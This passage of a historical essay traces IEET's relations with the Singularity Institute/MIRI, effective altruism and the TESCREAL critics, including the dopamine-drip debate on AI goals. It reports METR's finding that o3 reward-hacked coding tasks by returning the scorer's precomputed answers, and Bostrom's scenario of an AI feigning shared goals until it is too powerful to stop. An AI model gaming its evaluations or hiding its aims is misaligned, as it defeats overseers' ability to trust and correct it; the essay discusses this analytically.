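Hughes's complaint about politics is easier to test. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, described his first year in a candidate's statement reproduced in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010). He said he had enlarged the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, started a fellowship programme that mainly attracted graduate students, given press interviews, and travelled to talk to scientists about the risks of their projects.

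Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a similar mix of work a few years later. Yudkowsky was writing up open problems in Friendly AI, and other staff were organizing workshops and trying outreach and strategy projects. One researcher was developing a mathematical theory of how probability applies to statements in formal logic. Very little of this was aimed at governments, so Hughes was right about the facts.

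The institute had a reasonable defence. A law cannot usefully require developers to make superhuman AI safe if nobody knows how, and few officials took the subject seriously at the time. But governments can license or slow dangerous work before anyone has found a safe way to do it, and the institute gave that possibility little attention.

MIRI later changed course. In a 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the largest AI systems. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication. Hughes had insisted earlier that state action mattered, and Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion for a different reason, after losing hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time.

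### The contest for the World Transhumanist Association's board

In the *Zygon* article, Hughes also accused libertarians and Singularitarians of campaigning in 2009 to win control of the board of the association that he and Bostrom had helped to run. He said they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a leader of the seasteading movement. Hughes added that they had since come to dominate organized transhumanism with the help of money from Peter Thiel, a technology investor and the main backer of both the Singularity Institute and seasteading.

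Records from the time support parts of this story. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists Friedman among eight new directors that January. But it also lists Dvorsky, Treder, Mike LaTorra and Ben Goertzel, who all had positions at IEET. Since IEET people took half the places, the election was hardly a purge.

The larger change came a year later, in January 2010, when IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years. LaTorra and Goertzel stayed, and Goertzel was to chair the board. Vassar was standing for election, as was Joel Pitt, whose AI work the Singularity Institute had helped to fund. In the notice, IEET gave no reason for the departures and did not complain about them. It encouraged readers to look at the statements of two other candidates, an IEET intern and an IEET fellow.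 One reader commented that it looked like a formal "divorce" between the two organizations. Another thanked Hughes for having put up with "all those rightists".

Relations had not broken down completely before then. In August 2009, Hughes sent out the board's press release about its new executive director, according to an email reproduced in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (Clement, 2009).

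People who preferred the new leadership described the change differently. The longevity blog Fight Aging! had disliked the association's emphasis on government. During the January 2009 vote, its post *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* complained that the association's latest declaration contained more about policy and control than about progress. A later post, *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, judged that the association was serving its mission better than before, with a board that was "perhaps more energetic".

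The left clearly lost influence on the board, and some Singularitarians wanted seats on it. It is less clear that anyone forced Hughes and his colleagues out, since "stepping down" could describe either a defeat or a voluntary departure. There is even less evidence that Thiel's money affected the elections, although he funded organizations that Friedman and Vassar led. Goertzel, the new chair, also complicates Hughes's account, because he belonged to IEET and had worked with the Singularity Institute.

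### The dopamine drip

The technical dispute began in 2012, when IEET published *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. He was responding to a story that had become common in discussions of AI risk. In one version, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, programmers tell an all-powerful computer to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In another version, by the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, an AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

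Loosemore thought that these stories required the machine to be brilliant and stupid at once. To put everyone on a drip against their will, it would have to outwit the whole human race, which would take a very good understanding of what people believe and want. Yet it would also have to miss the obvious facts that people do not want to be drugged by force and that its makers never meant this by "happy". He asked why anyone should expect its reasoning to work perfectly everywhere else if it failed so badly there.

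Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI's staff, replied that the machine could know exactly what its makers had meant and have no motive to act on that knowledge. On this view, a clever machine would work out their wishes as a fact about the world, just as a burglar can know that a householder wants to keep the silver, but its actions would depend on the goals in its code.

Bensinger then considered the obvious remedy of telling the AI to do what its makers mean. Programmers would have to write that instruction into the first version of the machine, before it was clever enough to interpret it. They would have to specify what counts as "meaning" something, and a small mistake would remain even after the machine could recognize it. They could not ask the finished superintelligence for help, because they would need the answer before they built it.

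Loosemore answered that he had never made the claim Bensinger refuted, that a machine too stupid to understand an order would be too stupid to be dangerous. He was discussing the scenario as originally described, in which the AI sincerely tries to make people happy. He proposed that the AI's goal should include a check. Before acting, the machine would compare its plan with what people say they want, and stop if the two conflicted. Since the check would be part of the goal, the machine would want to carry it out and would have no reason to evade it.

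Yudkowsky had already considered such a check and thought it a good idea, but he worried that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore objected that a machine required to ask before acting would also have to ask before operating on anyone's brain. He argued that Yudkowsky's version failed only because it let efficiency override the requirement to ask.

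Loosemore found a gap in the dopamine story, but his answer assumes that programmers have already given the machine the right goal. One of Bensinger's defenders pointed out in the discussion that an AI that seems to act against goal X may have had a slightly different goal, Z, all along, in which case its behaviour would be consistent. The programmers might not notice the difference until the machine was in a situation they had never tested.

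Loosemore's longer essay tried to explain why the two sides imagined such different machines. He attributed the disaster stories to a design he called "Canonical Logical AI", which works through explicit statements and maximizes a single numerical score. As its designers imagine it, such a system never doubts a conclusion it has reached. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single badly worded goal can dominate. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the first type, while about seven billion of the second type already existed, namely human beings. In the conference version, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he predicted that a machine with a badly incoherent design would probably notice the problem itself.

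The human example only partly supports Loosemore. People do use context to interpret instructions, and very few would think a dopamine drip was what anyone meant by happiness. But people also often knowingly ignore each other's wishes, so a mind of the type Loosemore prefers can evidently understand a request and not care about it.

### What language models have shown

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much closer to Loosemore's design than to the logical one. They consist of vast numbers of simple connected units, and developers train them on text and feedback instead of writing a goal by hand. They also interpret ordinary requests sensibly, so a chatbot asked how to make people happier does not normally suggest drugging them.

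People on Loosemore's side of the argument have pointed to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write principles in plain English, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using them, and the developers then train it on the results. The method therefore uses the model's understanding of ethics to shape its behaviour, and nobody has to define "good" in code first. Bensinger had suggested that programming a machine to understand "be friendly" might be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly, but understanding turned out to be much easier.

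The evidence favours Bensinger on his main point, that understanding is not enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see how METR would score it, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour was what the user wanted, its answer was no every time.

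Cheating on a test is much less serious than seizing control of the world, and the low rate on the broader tasks shows that the behavior depends heavily on circumstances. But the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a machine clever enough to know what people meant will therefore do it. Loosemore could correctly reply that o3 had no built-in duty to check its plans with anyone. His proposal therefore remains open, but developers would have to train a model to respect that duty as well as understand it.

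### Disagreement within IEET

IEET published Loosemore without adopting his view, and its co-founder Bostrom disagreed with him. Bostrom made the same argument as Bensinger in *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 while IEET still described him as a Senior Fellow. He discussed an AI that has the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He wrote that the AI might well understand that its programmers had not meant this, but that its goal was to make people happy, not to do what they had meant. He also warned that it might study their intentions so that it could pretend to share them until it was too powerful to stop.

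Goertzel held a position between the two. In January 2012 he began a public exchange with Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with a list of points on which they agreed, including that powerful technologies had put humanity on a risky course and that AGI might threaten its existence. Goertzel nevertheless chaired a company that was trying to build AGI. He did not accept that researchers needed a complete theory of Friendly AI first, and expected them to learn how to make AGI safe partly by experimenting with early versions.

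## Effective altruism, IEET's 2016 change of focus and the TESCREAL debate

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, began funding work on existential risk in the 2010s and became the main funder of AI-risk work. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Effective altruists knew of IEET by 2013, but there is no sign that they ever funded it.

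### How effective altruists saw IEET

In September 2013 Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, talked to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations many effective altruists follow. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* lists five organizations he described as explicitly working on existential risk: FHI, MIRI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and IEET. His only comment on IEET was that it had a category for existential and emerging risks.

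In February 2014 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that grew out of GiveWell, listed IEET among seven bodies working on global catastrophic risks in general. The list also included the Lifeboat Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation. This was slight recognition, since the researchers called their review a "shallow investigation" and relied mainly on conversations with Shulman and with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They also admitted that they did not know much about these organizations' track records.

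IEET had far less money than the leaders of the field. FHI's budget was about $1.1 million in 2013, and MIRI's was about the same. FHI's budget covered the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, conferences and Oxford's overheads. Hughes put IEET's yearly income at a "couple of tens of thousands". If he meant $20,000 to $40,000, FHI and MIRI each had roughly 30 to 55 times as much. The comparison is loose because Hughes was speaking in round terms, and in 2016 rather than 2013.

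Shulman told GiveWell that no major philanthropist was yet giving in this area out of concern for future generations, but that many effective altruists probably would if GiveWell recommended something. Large donations followed, but IEET does not seem to have received any. IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) credits its university partners, its donors and a bequest from the Otten Trust, which supports only work on AI and human enhancement. IEET expected the bequest to total a million dollars over several years, a little less than FHI's budget for 2013 alone. IEET's *Annual Reports* web page thanks individual donors for funding every programme. Neither mentions an effective-altruist funder. Two people connected with IEET won AI safety grants in 2015 for their own research. IEET may still have had a small early grant that it no longer mentions.

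The two sides also had different priorities. Shulman thought AI was the largest existential risk because a hostile AI would become more capable over time, while a nuclear winter would become less deadly and let survivors recover. A donor who agreed would look for people working on how to control AI, but IEET's work on AI was mostly about jobs and politics.

### The 2016 letter

On November 3, 2016, Hughes wrote to IEET's supporters to propose a "major change of course". He no longer wanted to run the five original programmes as separate projects. He wrote that IEET had tried to do too much and had never had a short explanation of its mission for potential donors, and that other organizations were now doing better work in most of its fields.

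He gave Bostrom most of the credit on catastrophic risk. FHI had put the subject, and AI in particular, on the international agenda and had helped launch dozens of projects, including the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies.

Several of IEET's people were working on risk elsewhere by then. Baum, an IEET scholar, ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studied nuclear war, nanotechnology and other threats. IEET's managing director, Steven Umbrello, volunteered there. Wendell Wallach, a fellow, spoke around the world on technological risk. Another fellow, Patrick Lin, led the Ethics and Emerging Sciences Group, which worked on questions such as what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

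Hughes's praise for FHI seems at odds with his reference to IEET's critique of "apocalyptic and anti-political AI risk work". He also complained that some futurists still denied the risks or proposed "magical solutions". He did not name the people he meant, but he had used similar words about Friendly AI in 2012, so he probably meant the Singularity Institute's tradition rather than FHI.

Leaving the field made financial sense for IEET, which was too small to add much to FHI's research. But the groups Hughes praised had not yet done much to treat AI risk as a problem for democratic politics, the approach he thought was missing. In 2014, Open Philanthropy had listed the regulation of new technologies as a possible use of donations, but admitted that it had little idea which approaches would work. In 2017, just after IEET gave up its own programme, the field turned to the questions that interested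 IEET most, and FHI set up its AI governance programme.

### Technological unemployment and basic income

IEET had long promoted its own answer to AI, a universal basic income, which is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. If machines can do most jobs more cheaply than people, wages will no longer support most households, however much the economy produces. A basic income would share out the gains from automation. Hughes also argued that as the population ages and fewer workers support more pensioners, a payment to people of every age is fairer between generations than one that goes mainly to the old.

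The writer Marshall Brain and the philosophers Mark Walker and John Danaher developed the case for a basic income for IEET, and its journal published a special issue on the subject. Hughes linked this work to IEET's criticism of AI-risk groups, as though mass unemployment were the realistic version of the problem and extinction the fanciful one. But the two dangers are different, and both could be real. A basic income would help if machines did what their owners wanted and made only the owners rich, but it would do nothing about a machine that nobody could control. Likewise, a team that built a Friendly AI would still have to decide who got the profits or let the AI decide.

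Hughes wanted IEET to concentrate on building technoprogressivism into an international political tendency, starting with a book of policy briefings like those of the large Washington think tanks. In the 2013 survey, IEET's readers had ranked this second only to anti-ageing work. He chose it over basic income, which he thought had already won enough attention, since political parties had adopted it and the US president's economic advisers were debating it. He also wanted to counter the far right. Thiel had backed Trump, and Hughes wrote that libertarian and fascist transhumanism needed "a visible technoprogressive response".

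### Hughes on longtermism

Hughes gave his fullest assessment of effective altruism in IEET's *Are Children the Future*, an essay based on a talk in Montenegro in May 2024. The Lifeboat Foundation published part of the essay on its blog.

Hughes agreed with effective altruists on a good deal. Like most of them, he judges public policy by its consequences, and he called the work that they and AI-safety researchers had attempted "extremely important". But he objected to the calculation that, if the future might contain 10²⁵ people, even a minute chance of saving it outweighs any benefit to people alive today. He compared this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a mugger with no weapon gets a man's wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward. He added that the same calculation could make raising the birth rate as important as preventing extinction.

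He proposes instead to discount the future because we know so little about it. Nobody knows what kinds of beings will exist in the 22nd century or what they will value, and futurists have a poor record of prediction. He therefore starts with the interests of people now alive and steadily reduces the weight of any benefit until it reaches zero in 2100. By his figures, an action that brings benefits in 2035 counts six times as much as the same action bringing them in 2080. When he includes people who will be born this century, the ratio falls to four.

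Hughes admits that his answer depends mostly on the cut-off date. If the weight given to benefits falls in a straight line to zero in 2100, a benefit in 2035, 65 years before the cut-off, counts more than three times as much as one in 2080, 20 years before it. A cut-off of 2200 could have given a very different answer.

Extinction is a hard case for this method. We do not know what people will want in 2150, which is a good reason not to plan their lives for them, but we do know that they will not exist if humanity dies out first. Hughes replies that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on future people. About eight billion people are alive now, so a policy that reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average.

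That is a good reply, but the two views still lead to different priorities. In its 2014 review, Open Philanthropy quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. For Hughes, the last 1% of deaths would matter little more than any other 1%. A longtermist has reason to concentrate on the few threats that could kill everyone, while someone who accepts Hughes's discounting should care almost as much about disasters that leave survivors. In the journal version of the essay, Hughes (2025) criticized "an overwhelming focus on existential risk mitigation" and called for policies with nearer-term goals.

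His political complaint had also changed. In 2012 he had accused Singularitarians of ignoring governments. By 2024 he was writing that about a hundred AI-safety experts worked in US federal agencies and Congress, and that the movement was lobbying in Britain and the European Union. He now thought its biggest mistake was to say too little about the social and political changes that a free and equal future would require. He conceded that saying more might cost it some donations, but he thought it would help separate the movement from backers such as Elon Musk and the disgraced cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

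### The TESCREAL debate

Other critics on the left rejected the whole tradition, including Hughes's part of it. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is roughly the hope that intelligent life will spread through space and transform it, and rationalism refers to the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that these ideologies lay behind both the race to build AGI and the warnings that it would kill everyone.

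Torres had been involved in the movement. In the 2016 letter, Hughes named Torres among the rising public intellectuals whom IEET had promoted. In Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, Torres recalled attending a two-month workshop in Sweden in 2017 with Sandberg and others. Torres later decided that "eugenic fantasies" were at the heart of the movement's utopia.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher now at Vanderbilt University, replied on IEET's blog in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They agreed with some of the criticisms of the seven philosophies, and with more of the criticisms of the rich men who promoted them. But they argued that each philosophy had a progressive wing, which Torres and Gebru had ignored, and that treating all seven as one toxic bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite was conspiracy thinking. They also worried that wholesale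 condemnation would discourage the left from thinking about the future at all, just when new technologies made it necessary.

They were right that transhumanism has a progressive wing, as IEET itself and the World Transhumanist Association's surveys show. Hughes similarly wrote in 2024 that most effective altruists were liberals and "not crypto-racists or corporate shills", though he gave no figures. But transhumanism's progressive wing did not necessarily have much influence. IEET had a tiny budget while Thiel was paying for much of organized futurism, so a critic of Silicon Valley can reasonably concentrate on the wealthy funders.

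The accusation of conspiracy thinking is less convincing, because the overlaps are publicly documented. Bostrom moved from the extropians through IEET to FHI and longtermism, and most of the labels would fit Yudkowsky too. Hughes himself complained in 2012 about the Singularitarians' influence on transhumanism, and in his 2024 essay he described longtermists as "familial descendants" of the idea of the Singularity.

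A better objection is that people with a common background can want opposite things. The acronym covers both companies racing to build AGI and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop them. It also covers both libertarians who would put longevity clinics on offshore platforms and Hughes, who would have Medicare pay for the treatments. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether the label is informative. It gives some indication of where a person's ideas came from, but very little of which policies the person supports.

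IEET has to answer the charge of eugenics separately because it expects people to use technology to redesign "ourselves and our children". Hughes appeals to reproductive freedom, arguing that governments may help parents with money and services but must never tell anyone whether to have children. This clearly separates him from the eugenicists of the early 20th century, who had people sterilized by force. It answers less well the fear that millions of free choices, under enough social pressure, could also leave little room for disabled people. Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing about the acronym two years later, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

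### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had already made a narrower criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being. Few people hold all three views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic for a small group of those who do to define the dangers facing everyone else. They wanted a more diverse field and more public say over risk.

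The usual definition of existential risk illustrates the problem. Because it covers lost potential as well as extinction, a society that lived contentedly for a million years without advanced technology might count as a catastrophe. Whether it would be one is a question of values, and experts on risk have no special authority to answer it. They do have some authority on factual questions, such as how easily an engineered virus would spread, and a public vote would not improve their estimates. The case for democracy is therefore strongest on questions of what people should aim for and how much danger they should accept.

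Hughes agreed more with Cremer and Kemp than with Torres. Like them, he wanted democratic control, and he argued in his 2024 essay that defending democracy was one of the few useful things people could do for later generations, who could then decide for themselves with better information. He differed from them mainly in seeing transhumanism as compatible with democratic control.

### IEET's current work on AI

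Most of IEET's research on AI today concerns effects that people can already observe. Since 2022 it has worked with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, which the philosopher Nir Eisikovits founded. IEET's *Research built on real collaboration* describes three postdoctoral fellowships, on the future of work, brain-machine interfaces, and social and international conflict. The partners have also published policy papers on automated therapy, AI agents in higher education, neurotechnology and virtual reality. A programme at IEET's affiliated centre in Turin trains young researchers to design AI that is safe, reliable and trustworthy. They use Z-Inspection, a method in which a team works through scenarios of how people would use a system and looks for ethical conflicts.

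Eisikovits doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), he called the danger "more philosophical than apocalyptic", and he worries more about people losing the habits and abilities that make them human. On *Prosthetic Gods*, the podcast he presents with Hughes, he usually plays the Luddite and Hughes the optimist.

They changed places for a live recording in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on May 30, 2026. According to Long Now Boston's *AI and existential risk* (2026), Hughes argued that AI might end the human race. He said that AI systems had begun to improve themselves, and that a tool as powerful as a nuclear weapon was dangerous in anyone's hands, whether or not it ever became self-aware. He also said that AIs reflect the interests of particular companies, users and groups. Eisikovits replied that Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on neural networks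 did not make him a good judge of what the machines would do. He thought that people predicting doom overrated intelligence as a source of worldly power, and that any catastrophe would still need "boots on the ground" and many steps that could easily fail.

Hughes was partly playing a role that evening, but the notes to the Prosthetic Gods episode *Live from Cambridge* also describe him as taking catastrophic outcomes seriously, and his argument fits his earlier views. He attributed much of the danger to the people and institutions that control AI, which makes it a danger that politics can address. His argument also holds up against Eisikovits's best point. A machine acting alone might well fail because it lacked the means to act in the physical world, but a government or company that used AI as a weapon would provide those means.

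IEET has also begun to feature campaigners who want to halt AI development. In its May 2026 newsletter, IEET (2026) recommended a forum on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had held in Washington, and a London Futurists discussion that included a speaker from Pause AI. It also promoted a talk in which Hughes proposed running AI as a public utility and guaranteeing everyone a share of computing power.

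In September 2026 IEET and the London Futurists held a two-day conference in London. David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, sits on IEET's board. The advertised programme, London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, listed talks by Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK on becoming an activist against extinction risk and by Mark Robinson of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative on a future international AI agency. Hughes had chosen a similar subject to Robinson's at Mountain View in 2008.
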